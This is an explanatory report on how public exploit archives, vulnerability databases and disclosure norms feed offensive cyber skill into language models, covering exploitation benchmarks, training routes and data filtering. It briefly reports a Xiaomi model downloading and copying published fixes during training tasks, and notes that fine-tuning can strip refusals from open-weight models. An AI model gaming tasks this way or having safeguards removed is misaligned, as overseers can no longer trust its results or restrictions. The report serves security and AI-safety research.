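# Public exploit archives and disclosure norms as a source of offensive cyber training data

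## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the ways models learn about them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what it should not. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, for example to run the attacker's own program on someone else's computer. For more than thirty years, security researchers have published both in databases, code archives, mailing lists and conference talks, to warn the people at risk and to teach one another. Companies that build large language models (AI systems that learn to produce text and code from enormous numbers of examples) train them on public text and code, so the models learn from this published material too. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's hacking skill comes from this material, and about whether anyone could limit that skill by withholding some of the knowledge.

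### From a flaw to a working exploit

Hotel door locks are a good everyday example. In 2022 a team that included Ian Carroll and Lennert Wouters found weaknesses in Saflok, a line of keycard locks from the Swiss company dormakaba. With a pair of forged cards, they could open a door almost at once. Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerability in Saflok's RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (2024) quoted a count of 3 million doors with these locks, in 13,000 properties and 131 countries.

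The weaknesses in the lock are the vulnerability. The team's pair of cards is a proof of concept (PoC), which shows that a vulnerability is real. Many PoCs do nothing a criminal would want. A typical one only makes a program crash, though this one did open doors. A full exploit does what the attacker wants, and a reliable exploit does it nearly every time, even for someone who never understood the flaw.

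A patch is the vendor's repair, and patching a lock takes longer than patching a phone. According to *A Vulnerability in Hotel RFID Door Locks Opens All Rooms*, every lock needed new built-in software or replacement, and hotels also had to reissue keycards and upgrade front-desk systems. ASIS International's *Security Vulnerability Allows Intruders to Unlock Hotel Rooms Using Forged Keycards* reports that the researchers told dormakaba about the flaw in September 2022 and met its representatives at least 14 times. Hotels began upgrading in November 2023 and had updated or replaced 36 percent of the affected locks when the researchers went public in March 2024.

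A vulnerability is called a zero-day while its vendor does not know of it or has not patched it, and an n-day once it is public or has a patch. The Saflok flaw became an n-day around November 2023 but remained dangerous because nearly two thirds of the doors still had the old lock four months later. Presumably for that reason, the team published a warning and an outline but, according to Kaspersky's *Unsaflok*, withheld the full details and the PoC. Security researchers have long disagreed about how much to publish and when.

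The standard severity score for vulnerabilities includes a component for how widely knowledge of an exploit has spread. *Exploit Maturity*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the component's three levels: unreported, proof-of-concept (PoC) and attacked. A flaw is unreported when nobody knows of public PoC code, attempts to exploit it, or public tools that make exploiting it easier, so a PoC that a researcher keeps private does not change the score.

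Most of the work in building a reliable exploit comes after the PoC. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploit development into five stages for flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The attacker's input must first reach the flawed code, then trigger the flaw, which often causes a crash. Next, the attacker gains a controlled, repeatable effect within the program's own security boundary, and then similar control beyond it. In the final stage, the attacker has full control and can run their own code. For the middle stages, the benchmark's grader repeats each attempt under changed conditions so that a lucky success does not count.

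Models that can handle the early stages of exploitation often fail at the later ones, so a claim that an archive "teaches hacking" should specify the stage. In Lee and Brumley's tests of May 2026, eight publicly available models were given the patch and could usually reach the flawed code and often cause a crash, but only one got past the security boundary, on a single flaw out of 41. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests a later stage. In each of its 898 tasks, the model receives an input that already triggers the flaw and must produce a working exploit. With the software's standard defences switched off, the best model, again Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 tasks, each within two hours.

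### Four routes from publication to model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, is a base model with broad general knowledge. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, lists public web pages, books, academic papers and code among the data sources. The larger model's text-only stage alone used 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Exploit material can end up in such a corpus without anyone selecting it. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, the company's head of adversary simulation, points out that any public blog post, code repository or conference recording about a new technique can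 become training data. Pretraining data includes nothing published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on chosen examples. In security, the examples often come from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which players attack deliberately vulnerable systems and prove success by submitting a hidden string called the flag. For *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two models attempt 658 challenges from a public teaching archive run by Arizona State University. They recorded the trajectory of each attempt, meaning its full sequence of actions and results. Fine-tuning three open models on 486 successful trajectories raised scores on contest benchmarks by up to 9.9 percentage points.

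Developers also connect models to search engines, databases and command lines, so a model can look up information published after its knowledge cutoff while it works. CTF-Dojo collected 8,361 write-ups, the solutions that contest players publish afterwards, and matched some of them to 150 of its challenges. With a matching write-up in the prompt, models' success rates rose by as much as 64 percent in relative terms. Xiaomi's model looked up answers in ordinary programming tasks when it wasn't meant to. Asked to repair a bug in an old version of a program, it sometimes downloaded a newer version and copied the published fix. Xiaomi then cut the training machines off from the network. To prevent similar copying in ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues use a second AI system to review each attempt and reject any that reproduces a known public exploit.

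The remaining route is practice in training environments built from published material. A training environment is a runnable system in which a model attempts a task and a program checks whether it succeeded. Developers use these environments for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Xiaomi, for example, builds security tasks from the archive of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs and files a report on each flaw it finds. Xiaomi counts tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases. For each one, Xiaomi rebuilds the program as it stood when the flaw was present, then gives the model the source code, the runnable program, and a description of the type of flaw and the function in which the crash must occur. The model has to produce an input that triggers that flaw.

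Checking the result is hard because a large program may have dozens of ways to crash besides the intended bug. CyberGym, an earlier benchmark, accepted an input if it crashed the old version but not the patched one, so it rejected correct inputs when the patch was incomplete. Using another language model as the judge gave inconsistent verdicts on the same input. Xiaomi's checker accepts an input only if the type and location of the crash match the archived report.

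The archive in this case supplies problems and an answer key but no worked exploits, and the model learns from its own attempts. Xiaomi put the cost of all reinforcement learning for the larger model at $2.6 million, with security as one of four kinds of task. The tasks stop at triggering a flaw, the second of Lee and Brumley's five stages.

These routes overlap in practice. The CTF-Dojo team gave its models write-ups as hints, kept the successful attempts, deleted the write-up text from them and trained on the rest. A search of that training set would find no published write-ups, although write-ups had helped to produce it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises a related concern about the same data, that the flag shows an attempt succeeded but nobody examines how it succeeded before the attempt becomes training material. Models also learn from other models through distillation,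 in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and that it can spread abilities even from closed models.

This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone can download such a model and run it privately, and Bengio and colleagues observe that attackers who do so are outside any oversight. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, add that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals and that the developer has no effective way to update safeguards after release. A company that serves a closed model can still block a request or close an account. Leaving material out of the training data is one of the few limits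 the developer of an open-weight model can still set, though anyone who downloads the model can try to fill the gap through fine-tuning, lookup or new training environments. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the removed knowledge, though that knowledge concerned biological weapons, not hacking.

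### Can holding back data limit offensive skill?

Keeping a particular kind of exploit data away from models can limit a skill only if the skill requires that data, the data is scarce, its holders can guard it, and other people would find it hard to recreate. If any of these conditions fails, withholding the data will at best delay models in acquiring the skill.

Need is the most disputed of the four. Filtering rests on the premise, stated in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), that "model capabilities directly distill their training corpora". Zhuo, Ding and colleagues reply that many attacks come from general reasoning about systems and from coding skill, which remain after a developer has deleted every exploit from the corpus. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2025), cited in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, complicate both positions. They found, across more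 than 10,000 test items, that a model's security knowledge did not translate into ability to attack or defend. If that is right, withholding facts may do little to limit this ability, while withholding records of practice might do more. The direct test is to compare models trained or run with and without the data, at a named stage.

Descriptions of flaws are plentiful, but Zhuo, Ding and colleagues say that records of complex attacks on real systems are hard to obtain, partly because releasing them raises ethical problems. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) says that complete traces of attacks on websites, including the failed attempts, are scarce. It reports 49 failures for every success and considers the failures essential for teaching a model precision. The paper argues for specialised security models, which may bias its claims about what general models lack. Data can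 also be scarce without being needed, so scarcity and need have to be assessed separately.

Whether anyone can guard the data depends on who holds it and what else reveals it. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* attributes the gaps in the public record to disclosure norms, non-disclosure agreements and commercial advantage, all of which already restrict access to the data. Information can still get out in unexpected places. Google does not publish the inputs that its automated tools generated to trigger the flaws, so Wang and colleagues could not use them when assembling their browser tasks. They instead recovered triggering inputs from the tests that developers had shipped with the patches.

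Withheld exploits can also be recreated. The Saflok team can keep its PoC private indefinitely, but dormakaba's locks have been on the market since 1988, and anyone with patience and a lock could look for the same flaws. Recreating material for models to learn from is getting easier. Some of the flaws in ExploitGym came without a triggering input, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and then checked the results by hand. The CTF-Dojo team's software builds a runnable challenge in half a second on average, while an expert may need an hour. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) generates synthetic training trajectories without a runnable system. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* lists what the internet lacks, but it also describes training an 80-billion-parameter open model on generated data. It will take experiments to tell whether such substitutes teach the later stages of exploitation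 as well as real exploits would.

There are four main responses to the problem. Some people think the archive, combined with general coding skill, already gives models what they need, so it is too late to withhold anything. Others want developers to keep published exploit material out of training data, much as *Deep Ignorance* did with another dangerous subject. Fussell, at IBM, expects practitioners to publish less of their leading-edge work and sees real benefits in that, but acknowledges that the older material remains available. A fourth group would leave the public record alone and protect unpublished material, such as failed attempts, full traces and tools that have never left a company or a private channel.

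## What the public exploit archives contain

Public exploit archives differ greatly in how much they could teach a model. A CVE record may be one paragraph about a flaw. A module for Metasploit, a free attack toolkit, is software that a user can run against a live system without knowing how the flaw works. A government database, patches, contest solutions and tens of thousands of scripts of uneven quality fall between these two.

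### From description to tool

The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability a standard number, so that vendors, journalists and scanning tools can all refer to the same flaw. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched it in September 1999. It began with 321 entries, according to *The Effect of Common Vulnerability Scoring System Metrics on Vulnerability Exploit Delay*, by Feutrill, Ranathunga and colleagues. Each record holds the number, a short description, the affected products and links to further reading. Hundreds of vendors and other organisations now assign numbers, many of them for their own products. The whole list is on GitHub as structured text, and the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman has invited anyone to download it and run their own queries.

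The CVE list leaves out some vulnerabilities and includes some bugs that are not vulnerabilities. For its first two decades, the CVE programme generally did not number flaws in online services, as opposed to software that people install, and a vendor that assigns its own CVE numbers can decline to issue one. The Linux kernel team, the third-largest source of CVEs in 2025, knows that some of its records describe ordinary bugs. According to jericho.blog's *what do 2025 cve numbers mean* (2026), the team numbers them anyway because "any bug could be a security bug".

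The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 2005, takes in every CVE record. In a step called enrichment, NIST's analysts then add a severity score from 0 to 10, a machine-readable list of affected versions and a label for the type of mistake behind the flaw. The label may be the most useful part for training a model, because it connects flaws in unrelated products that come from the same type of mistake.

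NIST can no longer enrich every record in the National Vulnerability Database. A government audit traced the backlog to February 2024, when the contract for the analysts lapsed (Help Net Security, *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, 2026). The backlog was around 13,000 records that year and more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, even though the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025 alone. In April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and web browsers (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). Other records stay in the database with no date for enrichment.

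The change matters less for severity scores than it seems, since the auditors found that nearly 80 percent of submissions already included one. Records for obscure products will probably suffer more, because nobody may add the version list or the weakness label. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds the CVE programme, fills some of the gap with its own enrichment programme. NIST and CISA are both planning larger changes. In August 2026 NIST asked for public advice on adapting the NVD to AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA's plan for the CVE programme covers the content of the records (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*).

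A patch often reveals more than either database. Open-source projects publish every change to their code, including the lines removed, the lines added and a short message. Some changes also include a test that triggers the old bug. Nobody maintains these patches as a single archive, and nobody has a reliable count, partly because developers often fix security flaws without labelling them as such. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes in *The State of Exploit Development* (2020) that a capable reverse engineer can develop an exploit from the patch. Closed software makes this harder. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), but for closed products an outsider has to compare the compiled program before and after the fix.

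CTF write-ups include reasoning more often than the other archives do. Players have competed in these contests since the 1990s, and they post solutions on personal blogs, on GitHub and through CTFtime, a site that indexes contests. A good write-up explains what the player noticed and why it suggested a particular flaw, and it includes the script that retrieved the flag. CTF-Dojo collected 8,361 write-ups, which is a lower bound on the total. The weakness of this material is that contest designers plant the flaws, and players know there is one to find.

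GitHub has no editor who reviews proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) and no fixed format for them. An upload is typically a script and a page of explanation. Staff at VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, read these repositories one at a time, and *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that dozens appear every day. GitHub supplies 14 to 20 percent of the exploit code that VulnCheck tracks in a given year. The rest comes from other code-sharing sites, researchers' blogs and curated archives.

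The best known curated archive is Exploit-DB. A hacker with the handle str0ke started it in 2004, and the training company Offensive Security took it over in November 2009. Each entry contains the exploit code, an identifier, the author, the date, the platform, the type of exploit and, where one exists, a CVE number. Unit 42 counted 45,450 entries in August 2020, and Feutrill and colleagues had found nearly 40,000 two years earlier. The oldest entry dates from August 1988. Web applications have been the most common target since 2003, so the archive has many more attacks on website software than on targets such as browsers or phones.

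Metasploit is the most reusable of these sources. H. D. Moore started it in 2003, and the security company Rapid7 has owned it since 2009. In 2025 it held roughly 2,500 exploit modules, a small fraction of Exploit-DB's total. The modules share a common framework, so a user who can run one can run nearly all of them. Each module's author must state which versions it works against and rank its reliability, from "excellent" for an exploit that should never crash its target to "manual" for one that hardly ever works unaided. Reviewers check the code before accepting it.

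### Log4Shell from advisory to module

In late 2021, one vulnerability appeared in almost all of these archives within a few weeks. It was in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to write log files. Certain text in a log message made the library contact another server and load what it found there, which could include code. An attacker could take over a program by getting it to log such text, and programs often log text that strangers send them, such as usernames. Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November. Free Wortley of LunaSec, a security company, named it Log4Shell in an early write-up on 9 December.

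Apache wrote its advisory for administrators, listing the vulnerable versions, the severity of the flaw and steps to disable the dangerous feature if they could not upgrade immediately.

The CVE record, CVE-2021-44228, gave the problem a common name on 10 December. Its description was unusually informative because it identified the faulty feature, how an attacker could reach it and the result. Many CVE descriptions contain much less. A typical one may give only the name of a product, a type of flaw and the words "remote attackers".

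NIST's analysts scored the Log4j flaw 10.0, the maximum, because an attacker could use it over the network without a password or any help from the victim. They added weakness labels that linked it to older flaws in which programs trusted outside data. They also compiled a long list of other companies' products that contain Log4j. An attacker can use this list to choose targets, though it doesn't help explain the flaw.

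The Log4j patch showed which code was vulnerable. It had been visible in the project's public repository for several days before the announcement, so someone reading the changes carefully could have learned of the flaw early. The patch was also incomplete. Within days, Apache assigned the remaining problem a second CVE number and issued another release. Comparing the two patches shows what the first one missed.

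PoCs were circulating on GitHub and Twitter by 9 December. They included the exact text to send and the server that had to answer, which the earlier records had left out. Many authors had tested their PoCs only against a small program of their own. Newer versions of Java blocked the simplest form of the attack, so a PoC that worked on its author's laptop could fail against a real target, and the repository usually didn't explain why.

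Metasploit's contributors then added a scanner and, over the following weeks, exploit modules that an attacker could use without knowing Java. Such a module runs the attacker's server, tries the malicious text in many parts of a web request and chooses code that suits the target's operating system. Other modules adapted the attack to particular products, such as VMware's vCenter.

None of the six records describes how Chen found the flaw or what he ruled out first. Log4Shell is also far better documented than most vulnerabilities, which have no documentation beyond the database entry.

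### How many vulnerabilities have a public exploit

In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) measured the share of CVEs with public exploit code because nobody had a historical baseline. They looked for exploits for every CVE number issued in the six years since two common exploit repositories became available. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, later ran a similar count on newer records for *Why Early Visibility Matters*. Dividing the number of distinct CVEs in Exploit-DB by the number in the NVD, using figures from Feutrill and colleagues, gives a third estimate for an older period.

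| Count | Vulnerabilities | With a public exploit | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feutrill and colleagues | 106,764, up to mid-2018 | 22,048 (21%) | median six days for flaws from 2018 |
| Householder and colleagues | 75,807, over six years | 3,164 (4.2%) | median two days, mean 91 |
| Tenable | 63,862, January 2024 to September 2025 | 1,665 (2.6%) | under seven days for 56%, mean 43 |

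The three teams used different exploit sources, so the 21 and 2.6 percent figures are not directly comparable. A decline is still plausible, because writing a CVE record takes far less work than writing an exploit and the number of records has grown enormously. The gap between median and mean is easier to interpret, since it appears in both of the later counts. Most public exploits appear within days, but a few appear months or years later and raise the average.

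Unit 42 matched 11,079 of its 45,450 Exploit-DB entries, or 24 percent, to a CVE. Two years earlier, Feutrill and colleagues had collected 28,088 entries with a CVE number, which would be about 70 percent of the archive at that time. Unit 42's figure is probably an undercount, because Exploit-DB is unlikely to have deleted 17,000 references in between. Feutrill and colleagues also describe reading the number off each exploit's page, whereas Unit 42 does not explain its matching. Even by the higher count, about 12,000 exploits had no CVE number, so anyone who searches a dataset for CVE numbers to find exploit material will miss them.

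An exploit can also be published before the flaw's CVE record. Unit 42 found that 80 percent of the exploits it had matched to CVE records appeared before the record, on average 23 days before. It also looked up patch dates by hand for a sample of 500 high-severity exploits and found that 14 percent had come out before the patch. A model whose knowledge cutoff falls between the publication of an exploit and its CVE record could have been trained on working code for the flaw but not on the CVE entry.

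### The jump in 2026

The CVE programme took more than 18 years to reach its 100,000th entry, which Rapid7's *CVE 100K* (2018) reported in April 2018. In 2026 it added that many in less than eleven months. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new records by 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. In June the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, expected about 66,000 for the year. By mid-September the count had passed 67,000 and the forecast had risen to 96,000, according to O'Flaherty. CVE.ICU's total had passed that forecast by 14 November.

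Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI tools. VulnCheck credited the best known effort, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, with only 442 CVEs by 9 November, under half a percent of the year's total. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that some of the rise comes from GitHub and VulnCheck expanding their cataloguing and filling in old records.

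Doubling the number of CVEs therefore does not double what can be learned about exploitation from the archives. Many of the new records come from vendors that examine their own products. Business Standard reports that Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one Chrome update, and a company that finds its own flaws has little reason to publish exploits for them. As a rough comparison, VulnCheck's staff handled about 20,000 public exploits and analyses in 2025 and more than 17,800 by mid-August 2026, a pace about 40 percent higher, while the number of CVEs more than doubled. If Tenable's 2.6 percent figure still holds, about 2,600 of every 100,000 new CVEs would have public PoCs.

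### Fake and empty exploits

Much of the extra PoC volume is junk. For a couple of years VulnCheck's reviewers accepted about 51 percent of the GitHub exploits they examined, but in 2026 they accepted only about 45 percent. Since 2025 they have recorded a reason for each rejection, which makes Peterson's account more useful than the pass rate alone.

The most common reason for rejecting a repository is that it contains no exploit. It may be an empty placeholder, a summary of somebody else's advisory, or a script that only tests whether a system is vulnerable. Many of these are AI-generated. The next most common reason is that the exploit is fake. Fakes look like exploit code and show signs of AI authorship, but they do not work. Peterson thinks people post them for attention or to improve a CV. Other rejected repositories contain malware that targets whoever runs the supposed exploit, deliberately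 obfuscated code, links to buy an exploit, or copies of other people's work.

VulnCheck sells a filtered feed, so it gains if customers distrust the unfiltered one. Its standard is also stricter than a model trainer would need. A script that only checks for a flaw is still useful for learning to recognise it, and an honest summary in plain English may be more useful than a page of uncommented code. Fake exploits are worse training data because they pair confident explanations with code that never worked, and nothing in the text distinguishes them from real ones. Running the code against the vulnerable program would expose the fakes, but that requires building the program first, which most people who collect text by the terabyte do not do.

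### What the archives leave out

Almost nobody publishes failed exploit attempts. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* reports 49 failed attempts for each success, which suggests how much is lost when only the finished exploit goes online. Exploit-DB has no field for what the author tried first. Apart from write-ups and the better research blogs, the archives also contain little about why the author suspected that part of the program, or how they chose among several ways of exploiting it. A model trained on these archives therefore sees finished exploits much more often than the work that led to them.

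Information about reliability is nearly as scarce. Metasploit's ranking is the only systematic record of it in these archives, and it covers only modules that someone thought worth adding. Exploit-DB's staff mark some entries as verified, meaning the exploit worked for them, but the mark doesn't show how often it would work elsewhere. People who write later-stage exploits for modern browsers and phones spend much of their time making them reliable, and their methods seldom reach a public archive.

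The archives also cover some kinds of system better than others. Householder and colleagues found that some categories of vulnerability are much more likely than others to attract published exploit code, while a higher severity score raised the odds only slightly. Anyone with a laptop can install a free web application and attack it, but writing and testing an exploit for a power-station controller or a hospital scanner requires the device or a good simulation, and often the manufacturer's permission. Help Net Security describes a newer gap, the throwaway applications that people generate with AI assistants. These often contain flaws, but no registry lists them.

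The archives also lag behind what researchers know. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* compared more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic had reported through Glasswing with the 126 that had become CVEs in VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026. Some of those findings may be duplicates or harmless bugs, and others are presumably waiting for patches. Private companies and governments also hold exploits, and Unit 42 warns that its 45,450 public exploits are only a small part of the total.

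### Whether the archives are in training data

Groups that build open training corpora usually publish their selection rules, so their documentation answers part of this question. The Pile, a text corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, drew its code from GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, the site's equivalent of likes. Metasploit was eligible with tens of thousands of stars, but most PoC repositories have only a handful and were excluded. That rule would also have kept out most of today's fakes, since Peterson found that AI-generated ones attract few stars. EleutherAI then kept only a sample of the eligible code, so even a famous repository might have been left out.

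Later corpora selected code by licence. The Stack, a source code collection that the open research project BigCode published in 2022, included only code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. Metasploit's BSD licence is permissive. The filter excluded Exploit-DB's repository because it uses the GNU General Public License, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source on the same terms. It also excluded code with no licence, which includes many PoCs. BigCode's second version, published in 2024, included unlicensed code but still excluded code under licences like Exploit-DB's.

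These rules protect authors' rights and affect security material only by accident. The first version of The Stack could include the most polished public attack toolkit while excluding rougher scripts that are harder to use. For the second version, BigCode also removed files that an antivirus scanner flagged. Such a scan probably catches some exploits, because antivirus products often treat exploit code as malware, but it will miss many without a known signature.

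Licence filters also miss some exploit code, because people copy exploits from Exploit-DB into their own repositories and attach whatever licence they like. Blog posts quote the code in full, and most web corpora have no licence filter. Common Crawl, a non-profit that saves copies of billions of web pages, is the main source for these corpora, and its crawler can pick up advisories, NVD pages and write-ups like any other public page. Patches can also enter training data as code changes. BigCode trained its StarCoder model in 2023 partly on a sample of code changes from GitHub, so the training data included some code from before and after a developer's edit.

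Material that is eligible for a corpus may still be absent from it, and only a search can show what the corpus contains. Search tools exist for several open corpora, but the results depend on the search term. A query for "CVE-2021-44228" would probably return mostly news stories and upgrade notices, which are weak evidence of how much exploit code is there. A distinctive line from a Metasploit module would give better evidence, although it would miss rewritten versions. To compare archives, an audit would have to sample entries from each, including Exploit-DB's unnumbered entries, search for passages from them and report the hit rate by archive.

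Outsiders cannot do even that for closed models. Their developers tend to disclose broad categories of training data, such as public web pages and code, rather than specific sites or repositories. If a model without a search tool can continue the text of an old exploit word for word, it was almost certainly trained on that text or a copy. If it fails, it may never have been trained on the exploit, may have been trained on it without memorising it, or may be refusing. Nobody outside the company can tell how often an archive appeared in the training mix, whether staff filtered out exploit code, or whether they paid specialists to write material that no public archive contains.

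## Disclosure rules and the measured effects of publishing exploits

Researchers can make a flaw public in two main ways. Under full disclosure, they release the details at once, whether or not a patch exists. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the vendor first and publish after a patch or a deadline. Until then, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it private, an arrangement called an embargo. Companies that sell exploits publish nothing. Few governments regulate disclosure, so researchers, vendors and website owners decide what the archives contain. Their decisions have changed several times and are changing again in late 2026 because of AI.

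### How deadlines became the norm

CERT/CC opened in late 1988, weeks after the Morris worm disabled a large share of the computers on the early internet. For most of its first decade, it passed vulnerability reports to vendors and published an advisory once they had a fix, so vendors could take as long as they liked. Administrators who resented the wait got an alternative in November 1993, when Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list. Its members posted full details of vulnerabilities and often working exploit code, which reached attackers, administrators and vendors at the same time.

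Both camps moved towards a deadline in 2000. A researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, a template for dealing with vendors. It gave a vendor five working days to reply. A vendor that replied and kept the researcher informed could expect more time. That October, CERT/CC announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch was available. It would still not publish exploits, because it expected them to harm more people than they helped. Some researchers found even Bugtraq too restrictive, and in July 2002 Len Rose started a lightly moderated rival called Full Disclosure.

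Google's Project Zero, a team formed in 2014 to find zero-days in any company's software, gave vendors an automatic 90-day deadline, after which it published its report, often with a PoC, even if users had no patch. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a fix. From 2021, when a vendor patched within the 90 days, Project Zero gave users 30 more days to install the patch before it published the details. Many other researchers adopted the 90-day deadline. China instead set a legal rule, which since September 2021 has generally forbidden researchers to publish a flaw before the vendor offers a fix.

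A dispute the same year concerned exploit code itself. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft patched a set of flaws in Exchange, its email server, that attackers were already using. Eight days later the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang uploaded a proof-of-concept exploit to GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and GitHub removed it within hours. Critics objected that Microsoft was deleting research about its own product after the patch was out. The researcher Marcus Hutchins replied that tens of thousands of Exchange servers still lacked the patch. That June, GitHub rewrote its policy to expressly allow exploits posted for research, but to let GitHub restrict material that someone is using the site to deliver in an ongoing attack.

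Most of these rules govern when a description of a flaw appears but give much less guidance on whether working code should come with it. The main institutions disagree on this. CERT/CC declined to publish exploits, Project Zero often includes a PoC, and GitHub hosts nearly anything. GitHub's rule probably matters most for the archives because researchers post so much exploit code there.

### Whom publication is supposed to move

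The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the best known case for full disclosure in a 2007 essay for *CSO* magazine, which called it "a damned good idea". By his account, researchers at first wrote privately to vendors, who ignored them or threatened to sue. When researchers announced only that a flaw existed, vendors called it theoretical. Vendors started fixing flaws reliably once researchers published the full details. Schneier argues that insecure software costs the vendor's customers far more than it costs the vendor, so the vendor treats a flaw as a public relations problem and acts when the publicity hurts. If so, coordinated disclosure works only because the researcher can threaten to publish. He adds that keeping a flaw secret protects nobody if attackers can find it themselves.

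Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, had made the opposite case in October 2001, after a summer of worms. In his essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, he accepted that researchers should look for flaws and that users should hear about them, but he objected to publishing step-by-step instructions and ready-made code. He argued that administrators need to know that a flaw exists, how serious it is and how to fix it, but not how to attack it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind Code Red about a month before the worm spread, yet the worm still infected hundreds of thousands of servers. Culp took this as evidence that public exploit details had failed to frighten administrators into patching.

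Schneier claims that publication makes vendors write patches, and Culp claims that it does not make customers install them. The measurements below suggest that both are largely right.

Later critics of publication looked at attack tools as well as individual exploits. In 2020 Paul Litvak, of the security company Intezer, collected 129 freely available offensive tools and searched malware for their code. He found that both criminals and government-backed groups used them. Tools that were hard to operate without understanding them turned up much less often, so Litvak suggested that developers make their tools harder to use. People who publish tools answer that defenders also need them to check that patches work, train staff and write detection rules. Making tools harder to use would probably deter fewer unskilled attackers now, because language models are good at explaining software.

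The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled how long an embargo should last when a vendor bears only part of its customers' losses. Without outside pressure, the vendor in their model releases its patch later than would be best for everyone, and the threat of disclosure makes it release sooner. Immediate publication is not the best policy in the model either, because it exposes users before any vendor could have a fix. The best deadline falls between immediate publication and the date the vendor would choose on its own, and it depends on the case.

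Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, asked a more awkward question in 2004: is it worth looking for flaws at all? Suppose researchers leave a flaw alone. With probability p, attackers find it, use it quietly and cause some private loss. The flaw then becomes public, and users suffer a further loss while they patch. If researchers find and publish the flaw first, they prevent the private loss but make the public loss certain. Finding and publishing therefore pays only when:

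p × (private loss + public loss) > public loss

If the public loss is three times the private one, disclosure reduces the expected loss only when the chance of rediscovery exceeds 75 percent. Rescorla found no clear sign in discovery rates for several operating systems that researchers were depleting the supply of flaws, which made him doubt that attackers would often find the same ones. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter later reported that discoveries of old flaws in OpenBSD, a carefully maintained system, declined over seven and a half years.

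AI changes both sides of Rescorla's inequality. If models make it likely that someone else finds the same flaw, p, the probability of rediscovery, rises and publishing becomes more worthwhile. If models also help attackers write exploits faster than users can install patches, the public loss rises, and p must be higher to justify publishing. The companies now shortening their deadlines cite the first effect and, to a lesser extent, the second.

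### What early exploit code does to patching and attacks

The evidence on vendors supports Schneier. Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Telang and Yubao Yang studied patch release dates in records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was already public. The comparison is observational, and flaws that leak early may differ from the rest, but the effect is large and also appeared in a second dataset. Project Zero's record also supports him. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. The deadline did not change over that period, so it cannot fully explain the improvement.

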